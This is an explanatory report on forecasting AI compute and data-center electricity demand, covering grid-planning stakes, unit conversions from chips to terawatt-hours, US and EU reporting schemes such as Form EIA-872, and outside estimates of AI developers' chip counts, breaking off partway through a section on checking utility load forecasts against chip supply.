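# Forecasting AI compute demand from companies' own data, and how far strategic reports can be trusted

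## What is being forecast, and who holds the data

A forecast of AI compute demand estimates how much compute, the processing that AI chips do, people and companies will want in coming years. Some compute is used for training, which means building a model from large amounts of data, and some for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. Companies that train and run models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are called AI developers, or labs. Data-center developers plan, build or lease out the buildings that house the chips, and may or may not belong to an AI developer.

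An AI developer knows better than any outsider how much compute it intends to use, but it also gains or loses depending on what suppliers, rivals and investors believe about that figure. A neutral body (one that collects data and publishes forecasts but does not benefit from a high or low number) therefore cannot simply add up what the companies report.

### Who wants the forecast, and what an error costs

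Grid planners have to act on forecasts because power plants take longer to build than data centers. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large AI data center often arrives within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission typically need three to seven years. The region runs short of power if the forecast is too low, and if it is too high, the utility builds for customers who never come and others pay for the plant. In a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren pointed out that utilities rely on data centers' own projections when deciding what to build, and often pass the cost on to households.

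PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power plants to be ready to run in a future year. According to the newsletter theenergynewsbeat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026), the auction for 2028/29 fell 6.831 gigawatts (GW) short of the reliability target, and the yearly cost has risen from $2.2 billion for 2024/25 to $16.4 billion. The target depends on a forecast. PJM expected peak load to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with 30 GW of that coming from data centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). If a quarter of that data-center growth didn't happen, peak load in 2030 would be 7.5 GW lower than forecast, a difference larger than the auction's entire shortfall. So customers may be paying for a real scarcity or for a mistaken forecast, and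 the price alone isn't enough to tell which.

Chip makers commit to factory space and components well before they deliver. If they forecast too much demand, they are left with unsold stock, and if they forecast too little, buyers have to wait or go to a competitor. Investors face the same risks with larger sums. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, put spending on AI chips and data centers at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, enough to absorb most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. AI chips also become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a chip that sits idle for a year is less competitive by the time it is used. Investors who rely on a forecast that is too low miss the returns, and AI developers then have less compute to rent.

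Governments want the figure for industrial policy as well as for grid planning. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) published modelling by McKinsey in which the country's AI load rises from 1.8 GW in 2024 to as much as 13.6 GW by 2035, with a possible 5 GW gap between demand and supply by 2030. British researchers and companies go without compute or depend on foreign sites if the forecast is too low, and public money supports capacity that nobody needs if it is too high.

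### Four quantities that share one name

Much of the disagreement about "AI demand" comes from people measuring different things.

Strictly, demand is the compute that users and AI developers would buy at a given price. When it exceeds supply, usage data don't show the excess. Epoch AI reported that the cost of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that buyers wanted more than they could get at the old price. Waiting lists are weaker evidence of unmet demand. DSIT described a cluster of AI chips for British researchers as oversubscribed by 350%, but many of those applicants would probably drop out if they had to pay commercial rates. For the same reason, a "compute gap" such as the British 5 GW depends on an assumed price, and a high enough price would close it without any new buildings.

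Compute in use is the processing that chips carry out over a period. Installed capacity is what they could carry out if they all ran at full speed the whole time, and utilization is the average share of that capacity in use. Installed capacity lags behind chip sales because chips take weeks or months to ship and install. Analysts usually measure both sales and installed capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used AI chip) that would provide the same processing power. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

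Capacity requested or announced is the loosest of the four. It includes applications for grid power, press releases and options on land. Data-center developers commonly approach several utilities about a project they will build in one place, which Xie and colleagues call rational risk management from the developer's side. A planner who adds up the applications therefore counts the same project several times. There is a precedent in power generation, where less than a quarter of the wind, solar and storage projects that joined the queue for a grid connection went on to operate.

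Xie and colleagues express the data-center load in a given hour as K × s, where K is the number of megawatts that companies actually build and s is the share of that capacity connected and in use. Suppose a utility holds requests for 10 GW. If companies build 4 GW and draw 70% of it on average, the average load is 2.8 GW. A newspaper could truthfully report 10, 4 or 2.8 GW as the region's AI demand.

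### From chips to gigawatts to terawatt-hours

AI developers plan in chips, utilities in gigawatts, and energy statisticians in terawatt-hours (TWh). A gigawatt is a rate, like the speed of a car. A terawatt-hour is an amount, like the distance covered, and a load of 1 GW that runs for a whole year (8,760 hours) consumes 8.76 TWh. Two steps lead from chips to energy:

Facility power = number of chips × power per chip × overhead

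Annual energy = facility power × utilization × 8,760 hours

Power per chip should include the chip's share of the power used by its server and network. Overhead, also called power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the whole site's power divided by the power of its computing equipment. It accounts for cooling and electrical losses. Utilization in the second line means average power divided by full power. It is somewhat higher than the share of chips at work, because idle chips still draw power.

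Take one million H100-equivalents at 1 kilowatt each, with an overhead of 1.2 and utilization of 70%:

- Computing equipment: 1,000,000 × 1 kW = 1 GW
- Whole site: 1 GW × 1.2 = 1.2 GW
- Average draw: 1.2 GW × 0.7 = 0.84 GW
- Energy in a year: 0.84 GW × 8,760 hours = about 7.4 TWh

The factors are multiplied together, so an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. At 50% utilization the same chips use 5.3 TWh, and at 90% they use 9.5 TWh. Overhead, measured by PUE, also varies. In the energy label that the European Commission proposed in September 2026, the best grade requires a PUE of 1.15 or less and the worst applies above 1.9, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The million chips would need 1.15 GW at a site with a PUE of 1.15, and more than 1.9 GW at a site with the worst grade.

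The power needed for a given amount of compute is falling, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centers it rents had 0.2 GW of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into roughly 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 1.1 in 2025. Over those two years, power grew between nine- and tenfold, while compute grew seventeenfold. These ratios are estimates, because the chip counts depend on assumptions about which chips OpenAI used. But a forecaster who assumes that power grows in proportion to compute will overestimate how much power is needed.

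Published figures also differ in what they leave out. DSIT gives the example of a medical model trained on 8 to 16 Nvidia A100 chips for a month, using 2,300 to 4,600 kilowatt-hours. That range matches 400 watts per chip for 720 hours, with nothing added for the rest of the server or for cooling, so a utility would meter considerably more.

### Who knows what

No company sees the whole chain from a planned model to a metered kilowatt-hour.

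| Holder | Knows about past and present | Knows about the future | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Compute they rent or own, and what they use it for | Planned training runs, expected users, contracts for more compute | Rivals' plans; whether suppliers will deliver on time |
| Cloud companies | Chips installed, and how busy customers keep them | Signed contracts, their own building plans | What customers rent elsewhere or will do when contracts end |
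| Data-center developers | Finished buildings and current leases | Sites, building schedules, applications for power | Which chips tenants will install, and how hard they will run them |
| Chip makers | Chips shipped, by type and buyer | Orders and factory bookings | Where and when the chips start running |
| Utilities | Metered electricity | Connection requests and supply agreements | What the electricity is for; requests for the same project elsewhere |

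The rows overlap, which creates a second kind of double counting. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the same chips can appear in both the developer's plan and the owner's. Sometimes the owner is a rival AI developer, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis. A neutral body that asked xAI what it owned and Anthropic what it used would count that site twice.

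Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller developers' models, advertising and recommendation systems, and other uses. Even with complete and honest plans from all five developers, a neutral body would still have to find out about this remaining compute.

### Measurements, plans and forecasts

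Even figures for past electricity use are estimates, because nobody meters the data center sector as a whole. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used about 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. That is an average draw of about 20 GW, and it covers all data centers, not only those that run AI.

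OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, but its internal figure of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 is a plan, meaning what it intends to have. A company can be sincere about a plan and still change it quickly. Xie and colleagues note that Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana at 2 GW in December 2024 and enlarged the plan to 5 GW in 2026. A weak year for revenue or a late delivery of electrical transformers would be enough to reduce a plan.

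A forecast is a judgment of what will happen, after allowing for plans that slip, shrink or duplicate one another. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centers to use roughly 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws on company reports, policy documents and news coverage, and projects that six large technology companies would go from using 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. That range comes largely from assumed expansion rates of 15%, 25% and 35%, so it shows what would follow from those rates but gives little indication of which is likely.

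Forecasts can change a lot before any events could confirm them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, expects US summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centers. According to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026), a federal official said this is almost 70% more than NERC's previous long-term forecast.

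### What existing bodies collect

Official statistics on data centers look mostly backward. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has proposed an annual data-center survey that would cover the year before each collection. EIA has not published the questions. When EIA (2026) described its pilot surveys to Senator Warren, it listed electricity use, on-site generation, building characteristics, cooling and server metrics, but not future compute. The senators had not asked about future compute either, though their requests ranged from hourly consumption to security deposits. The European Commission keeps a database meant to support "transparent and evidence-based planning". Sites of 500 kilowatts or more report to it each year, generally on the preceding calendar year. Under the September 2026 proposal, operators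 of unfinished sites could volunteer projections.

EIA does collect plans from electricity suppliers. Its annual survey of power plants includes units that owners expect to open up to ten years later, depending on the type of plant, according to EIA (2025). The agency has no equivalent survey for the data centers that will use the electricity.

Grid operators know more about future demand because they handle the requests for power. PJM has proposed a registry of loads of 50 MW or more at a single location. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that federal regulators have approved a similar registry and that Congress passed a bill on December 1 that would add computing sites to EIA's regular survey of utilities. The US Department of Energy wants more detailed tracking. In a filing about PJM, it argued for continuously tracking whether each project enters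 service or "is delayed, reduced, or cancelled", according to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*. Such records would let a forecaster calculate completion rates, the share of planned capacity that companies build on time. However, they would still only record megawatts at a site, and the customer on file may be a data-center developer or a cloud company whose tenants can change.

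In these data collections, the EIA, the EU and PJM do not ask AI developers how much compute they plan to use. Some of that information could come from securities filings, or from reporting under the EU's AI Act or Chinese regulation.

Five positions compete over how to fill the gap:

- Governments should require companies to report, a view in line with the case for data-center transparency in ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.
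- Analysts should estimate demand from outside, using evidence such as chip sales and power capacity, so that the result does not depend on the companies' candor.
- Forecasters should count only demand that a company has put money behind, through deposits or binding contracts.
- A neutral body should publish several scenarios in place of one forecast, because the uncertainty is too wide for a single number.
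- Companies should report voluntarily and in confidence to a body that publishes only totals, since they will share more when rivals cannot see it.

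## The case for requiring companies to report

The argument for compulsory reporting goes back to the 1973 Arab oil embargo on the United States, when the government had to make policy with figures that oil companies had chosen to provide. According to ARI, many people didn't believe those figures. Senator Glenn Beall told a 1974 hearing that citizens were asking whether there was an oil shortage at all, and a witness warned that people were "afraid of being taken for suckers". Congress created an agency to collect data from the companies that produced and consumed energy, and in 1976 it set up the statistical office that is now the EIA.

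ARI thinks data-center operators are in a similar position today, because they hold the figures and publish few of them. It cites a 2024 review of 13 large AI data-center operators, in which only Google disclosed how much electricity its AI hardware used, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately from the rest of the company. A company like Amazon can publish one total that also covers its warehouses and grocery stores. The comparison with 1973 isn't exact, because the argument then was about an existing shortage, whereas much of the argument about data centers is over capacity that nobody has built yet.

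Senators Warren (a Democrat) and Hawley (a Republican) give a second reason, which is to check whether companies keep their promises about power. In their letter to EIA (Senator Warren's office, 2026), they note that seven technology companies signed a pledge on March 4, 2026 to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need and to pay for grid upgrades. Checking this requires data on how much power each company uses, what it pays and which upgrades it made necessary. The senators therefore asked for hourly and peak consumption, electricity prices, the cost of upgrades and who bears it, and the energy that AI servers use compared with ordinary cloud computing. Without such data, they wrote, policymakers, utilities and local communities are "operating in the dark".

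A company that answers a voluntary survey may reveal useful information to a rival that stays silent. According to ARI, few companies report comprehensive figures, because they regard the details as proprietary. Requiring every company to answer the same questions reduces the disadvantage of answering candidly. The answers also use the same definitions, so a neutral body can add them up.

The senators argue that EIA already has the power it needs. Under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, anyone who owns or operates a facility engaged in "major energy consumption" must give EIA the information it specifies. EIA already requires electricity distributors to report their sales and prices every year.

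### From the pilots to Form EIA-872

EIA last tried a quick survey of this kind in 2024, when it used emergency authority to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose sites are also data centers, although they don't run AI. According to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use*, two mining companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and the data collection stopped.

The agency has moved more slowly this time. In March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilots after identifying 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, area (EIA 2026). It asked each company to report on at least one site. Companies in Texas and Washington state answered online, while EIA planned in-person interviews in the DC area.

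In its April reply to Senator Warren, EIA (2026) said each site would get only some of the questions, to limit the work involved. A second round would cover at least three more states, and both rounds were to end by September 30. EIA wanted to find out which questions produce good data, and it does not treat the answers as official statistics. Voltgrid News found no published results by late November. The number of companies that answered would be especially useful because it would show how well a purely voluntary request works in this industry.

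EIA proposed the national survey, Form EIA-872, in a Federal Register notice on November 27. Voltgrid News reports that it would cover every US data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment. EIA expects about 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend a total of 12,200 hours on it, which would cost them $1.16 million at EIA's hourly rate. That is about nine hours and $830 each. PJM's customers face $16.4 billion a year in payments to power plants, which depend partly on a forecast of data-center load. If the survey improved that forecast even slightly, the savings would be many times its cost.

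It isn't yet certain that companies would have to answer, since the notice doesn't specify. But EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Warren that the pilots were a step toward a "nationwide mandatory survey", and Senator Warren's office (2026) welcomed this as the agency's first such plan. The 1974 law gives Abbey the authority to require answers, so a mandatory survey is the most likely outcome. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews federal forms, still has to approve this one.

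ARI was wary of relying on Abbey's stated intention, since a new administrator or a smaller budget could end the project. It wanted Congress to write the survey into law and fund it.

### How a compulsory survey works

A survey begins with a list of sites, but the United States has no complete register of data centers, and EIA has to decide what counts as one. According to 商傳媒, EIA defines a data center as a building, or a clearly marked-off part of one, that houses servers, storage and network equipment, together with its cooling and backup power. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts. If four buildings on such a campus each held 0.8 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, none would reach the 1 MW threshold alone, but the campus would have to report because its total is 3.2 MW.

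A site missing from the list harms the data more than a site that doesn't respond, because statisticians can estimate the consumption only of sites they know about. The list also goes out of date quickly because companies build data centers so fast.

A higher size threshold reduces paperwork but also coverage. US data centers drew about 20 gigawatts (GW) on average in 2023, so a 1 MW site is about 1/20,000 of the total, and EIA would lose little by leaving out a few. A 50 MW threshold would capture the largest AI campuses with far fewer forms, but it would miss smaller sites that may together use a lot of power. EIA's threshold counts only computing equipment, while PJM's counts the whole load.

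The choice of questions determines what a forecaster can do with the answers. EIA's pilots, for example, asked how much electricity a site uses in a year. A site that uses 438 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year draws 50 MW on average, but it could peak at 55 MW or 90 MW, and grid planners have to build for the peak. The hourly data the senators requested would show that peak. ARI would also have operators report training and inference separately, because the power draw of a training run can jump or fall in less than a second, while inference is steadier and follows the hours when people use it.

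Once the forms come back, the agency checks them. Simple arithmetic catches some errors. A site with a maximum load of 100 MW can't use more than 876 GWh in a year, and a PUE below 1 is impossible because a building can't use less power than the equipment inside it. Other errors show up only when the agency compares the forms with outside records, such as the utility's bills. Statisticians then estimate the missing answers, usually from similar sites that did respond.

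EIA would publish only totals from Form EIA-872, because a 2018 law protects individual companies' answers. The senators had recommended that EIA make the collected information public, so they may not get all they asked for. National or regional totals are enough for a forecast, but they can't be used to check whether a particular company has kept its pledge.

The step from past use to a forecast takes several years of answers. Imagine that repeated surveys show new AI data centers drawing 40% of their capacity in their first year, 60% in their second and 70% in their third. Companies are about to open 3 GW of new sites. The forecast for those sites is then:

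- First year: 3 GW × 0.4 = 1.2 GW
- Second year: 3 GW × 0.6 = 1.8 GW
- Third year: 3 GW × 0.7 = 2.1 GW

A planner without the survey might have assumed the full 3 GW from the start. If other records show that companies complete only 80% of the capacity they have announced at this stage, the three figures fall to roughly 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 GW. The survey supplies the percentages in the first calculation, but the 3 GW and the completion rate must come from another source, such as a grid operator's records of planned sites.

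### What Congress has now required

Congress has since put part of ARI's request into law. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act mainly aims to speed up permits for energy projects, but it also has provisions on data centers. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on November 19, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026), and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*. The Holland & Knight account, dated December 2, still describes the House vote as upcoming. The president signed the act on December 3, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed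 at boosting energy projects*.

Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) describes the September 30 version of the bill, in which the reporting provision was Section 2114. It applied to a "data center entity", meaning an electricity customer, or a group of customers at one site, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. A factory with a server room was therefore not covered. The covered uses included AI training and inference, cloud computing and cryptocurrency. Senators renegotiated the treatment of data centers before the November vote, so the enacted section may differ.

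According to 商傳媒, the Act extends EIA's Form 861, which goes to electricity suppliers, to computing sites. Form EIA-872 would go to the data centers themselves. With both, EIA could compare a utility's sales with its customers' reported use, which would also help it find sites missing from its list. Neither form would show how much electricity a data center will need in five years unless EIA adds a question about it.

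A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán, which Congress has not passed, would require AI data centers above 50 MW to report their environmental impacts to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) contrasts it with a 2024 Senate bill that would have made reporting voluntary. Under the new bill, an operator whose report is more than six months late could face a penalty based on the size of the site and the length of the delay.

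### Texas, PJM and Europe

Texas offers the best evidence so far that data-center developers will answer a long list of questions. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, began an audit of more than 400 data-center projects in 2026 on Governor Greg Abbott's orders. Its survey had over 250 questions on energy, water, tax breaks, effects on nearby communities and the projects' resource needs. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* reports that 95% of the projects responded, although the state had previously struggled to get water figures from them.

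ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, then asked developers for permission to publish them. As of December 3, the developers of only six projects, fewer than 2%, were willing. Developers were reluctant partly because of the GPS coordinates, which ERCOT has since replaced with the county name. ERCOT won't publish a list of the projects whose developers refuse.

The high response rate may be due more to political pressure and the companies' dependence on ERCOT than to the survey itself. ERCOT runs the grid that the companies want to connect their projects to, the governor had ordered the audit, and lawmakers had already filed bills to restrict data centers. A statistical agency in Washington has less influence over the same companies. A 95% response rate also doesn't prove that the answers are accurate, and the total could still be badly wrong if the missing 5% includes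 the largest projects. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by December 10 and present its findings a week later.

The registry that federal regulators have approved for loads of 50 MW or more relies instead on utilities to report their customers, so the customers don't have to fill in anything. It extends to PJM, according to 商傳媒. The Department of Energy wants such records mainly for financial reasons. Howland reports that the department told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets and transmission between states, that tracking projects would help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

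A regional registry can expose a duplicate request when a data-center developer applies to two utilities inside PJM. If the second application goes to Texas, PJM won't see it, so catching these duplicates requires matching registries across the country. Federal regulators may also find it hard to require much more reporting. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for connecting large loads, partly because it intruded on state powers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). That decision concerned terms of service, not data, but any federal scheme that puts duties on a utility's retail customers could meet the same objection.

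ARI wanted data centers to come under NERC's reliability standards, which now bind the companies that generate and transmit power. NERC has since proposed standards for computing loads of 50 MW or more that connect above 100 kilovolts, according to 商傳媒. Under ARI's proposal, owners would submit their peak demand, technical models of the site and forecasts of the next day's consumption. Day-ahead forecasts help operators balance the grid, but they don't help anyone decide whether to build a power plant.

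The European Union has gone furthest in law. According to devtake's *US government is about to make data centers show their power bills*, it made disclosure mandatory in 2024. Its threshold of 500 kilowatts is lower than EIA's and should bring in many small sites. The reliability of the resulting total depends on the share of sites that file. Suppose sites with half of Europe's capacity reported 50 TWh. If the other half used power at the same rate, the true figure would be 100 TWh. If it consisted mainly of half-empty older buildings, the figure might be 75 TWh. Forecasters therefore need the response rate, by capacity as well as by number of sites, before they can use any European total. That rate would also be a better guide than the Texas audit to what a legal duty achieves, because EU operators have to report every year, not just once under political pressure.

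### Past electricity and future compute

Critics can point out two problems with these surveys. The surveys record past use, when a forecaster needs to know future use, and they measure electricity instead of compute.

Critics are right that the data from Form EIA-872, as EIA has proposed it, would be out of date when published. The 2027 survey would cover 2026, so if EIA published the results at the end of 2027, the figures would be about 18 months old on average. The International Energy Agency's projection for all the world's data centers implies growth of about 15% a year. At that rate, actual consumption would be about 23% higher than the published figures by the time they came out. The gap can be much wider for an individual AI developer. The capacity that OpenAI rents, for example, roughly tripled during 2025.

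But past figures still help predict future demand. A forecaster who knows how quickly earlier sites filled up can use that to estimate how quickly new ones will, as in the 3 GW example. Past figures are also needed to tell whether a forecast was accurate or inflated. If a utility expected a group of sites to use 500 MW in 2027 and they used 300 MW, there is reason to adjust that utility's next forecast downward.

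A compulsory survey could also ask about plans, as EIA's survey of power plants already does. A Senate bill, S. 3852, would do something similar for data centers. According to Congress Docket, an unofficial site that summarizes bills, new data centers would have to publish estimates of their utility use for their first year and the following five. Existing ones would also have to publish their actual use over the previous five years. Companies would have to disclose land they buy or lease for a data center.

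The past figures in that bill are easier to check than the estimates. If a company misreports last year's electricity use, its meter readings could be used to show that. An estimate for 2031 can't be shown to be wrong until 2031, and even then the company can say that its plans changed, which is often true. A law can force a company to give an estimate but can't ensure that the estimate is sincere or well informed. The estimates would be useful mainly if companies had to report every year, because each new report would help show how accurate the earlier estimates were. A land purchase is easier to verify, but it reveals little about when the chips will arrive.

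The complaint about units is harder to answer. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 1 GW of data centers like OpenAI's supported about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 900,000 at the end of 2025. A survey of electricity use would have shown no change. To measure that growth, EIA would have to ask which chips a site runs and how heavily it uses them. The "server metrics" questions in EIA's pilots may be a step in that direction.

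This matters a great deal to chip makers, investors and anyone else who wants to know about compute, but less to grid planners, who need megawatts in any case. The company filling in the form may not know the answer either, because a data-center developer often can't see its tenants' chips, let alone whether they were training a model or serving users. ARI's split between training and serving would therefore require answers from the tenants.

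EIA's existing powers may not let it require AI developers to report the compute they plan to use. The 1974 law applies to those who own or operate facilities that consume a lot of energy, and an AI developer that rents all its compute from a cloud company arguably does neither. The "data center entity" in the September version of the new Act is a customer that houses equipment, so that Act may not cover such a developer either. The requirement would probably need a new law. ARI comes closest to proposing one when it lists installed compute and the utilization of AI hardware among the figures that would improve projections, but both describe equipment that is already in place.

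## The case for estimating demand from outside

The main argument for estimating demand from outside is that a company can easily revise a plan or skew an estimate, but it can't easily hide a building, and it risks prosecution if it misstates its revenue to shareholders. Outside estimates therefore set aside what companies say about their demand and use chip sales, company accounts, building footprints, satellite images, and the generators and cooling equipment beside a site. Gianluca Guidi, who led a Harvard study of large data centers, took this approach for that reason. "We just wanted to find independent numbers," he said in Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026).

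Several records often cover the same activity. A chip sale adds to the seller's revenue and the buyer's spending, and some months later the chip is running in a building that a satellite can photograph. A company would have to buy the chips to inflate its demand in all of these records. Estimating from outside also covers AI developers that rent all their compute and might escape a compulsory survey, because somebody had to buy the chips they use.

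### From revenue to chip counts

Chip makers seldom publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works the number out from their revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the revenue that Nvidia reports from AI computing equipment. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this was $102.3 billion.
2. Subtract software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at 1% to 5%.
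3. Divide the rest among chip models, mainly using Nvidia's comments to investors about what it sold.
4. Divide each model's revenue by its average price, which Epoch AI estimates from press reports and analysts.

In the quarter that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell, its newest chip generation at the time. At Epoch AI's price range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that revenue corresponds to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100, so Nvidia sold roughly 0.7 to 0.8 million H100-equivalents of Blackwell that quarter.

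Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had shipped 4 million chips of the earlier Hopper generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell figure is 15% below Huang's, but its Hopper figure is higher than his, so the combined total is within about 2% of his.

Google's own chips, called TPUs, require more guesswork because Google doesn't sell most of them. It buys them from the chip designer Broadcom, whose accounts show about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025. Broadcom has said that custom chips make up about 65% of this, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to Google. To estimate the price per chip, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the parts and applies Broadcom's estimated profit margin of around 60%, so a chip costing $1,000 to make would sell for $2,500. The number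 of chips then depends heavily on which models Google bought. With $12 billion, it could buy 2.9 million of the cheaper v6e chips at $4,100 each, or 1 million of the newer v7 at $12,000.

Epoch AI made its largest known error with Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026, it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of them, but a month later Amazon reported 1.4 million. Epoch AI had started from two large sites, where satellite data and company statements suggested about 1 million chips, and had then assumed what share of Amazon's total was there. The actual share was probably much larger. Satellite evidence is good for the sites that analysts examine, but estimating a company's total from those sites also requires knowing their share of its chips, which images don't show.

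### Assigning compute to five AI developers

Chip sales show how much compute exists but not which AI developers use it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute was available to each of five developers, whether rented or owned, but not how busy the chips were. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, combines the ranges, and reports a median and an interval it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

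| AI developer | Estimate for end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chip purchases and a judgment about DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo estimating Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chip purchases and a judgment about the lab's share |
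| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company filings and satellite images of two sites |

For OpenAI, the calculation starts with the 1.9 GW the company disclosed. Epoch AI allows for rounding, general inaccuracy and a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling as well as computing equipment. It then assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of up to two quarters for installation.

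A second calculation divides the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025 by the going rental price. It gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% less than the 1.74 million estimated from power capacity. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Still, the agreement for 2025 makes it less likely that OpenAI's capacity figure was badly inflated, since an inflated figure should have implied more chips than the company was paying for.

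The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of data-center capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this figure as possibly biased and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It converts each megawatt into about 865 H100-equivalents, because about half of the power probably ran Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Anthropic's other chips. This gives a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute as OpenAI in 2025, although it had about 75% as much power capacity according to the memo. Cheaper chips, or growth concentrated late in the year, could explain the difference. Epoch AI also estimates that two Amazon sites gave Anthropic between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which fits the total once its other rented chips are added.

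Google and Meta own their chips, so Epoch AI can begin with its estimates of who owns the chips. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which some 69% were running at the end of 2025. The hard part is deciding how much of this served DeepMind, Google's AI lab, when the rest ran advertising, search and cloud customers' work. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of that half and 57% of the other:

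DeepMind's share = (0.5 × 0.35) + (0.5 × 0.57) = 46%

That is 46% of 3.42 million, or about 1.58 million. The final range is wide because the share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Meta's range is wide for the same reason. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab gets about half of the company's compute but calls the guess "vibe-sy".

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its compute was in two known places. Filings from its parent company, SpaceX, give chip counts for the Colossus sites near Memphis, and satellite images suggested that an expansion wasn't online in January 2026. Outside estimation works best for an AI developer with its own buildings and a parent company that must report to securities regulators, and less well for a lab inside a company that has many other uses for the same chips.

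### Checking load forecasts against chip supply

Outside evidence can also test other people's forecasts. A data center without chips draws very little power, so the world's supply of chips limits how much new load can appear. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) used this limit to check forecasts by US utilities and grid operators.

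It first added up their data-center forecasts, taking the low case where there was a range. The forecasts covered 77% of the US power sector and rose from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, with 57 GW of that growth between 2025 and 2030. It then estimated that each AI chip, with its share of other equipment and cooling, would need a little over 1,500 watts in 2025 and more than 1,750 by 2030. Dividing each year's growth by that year's power per chip gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year for the United States.

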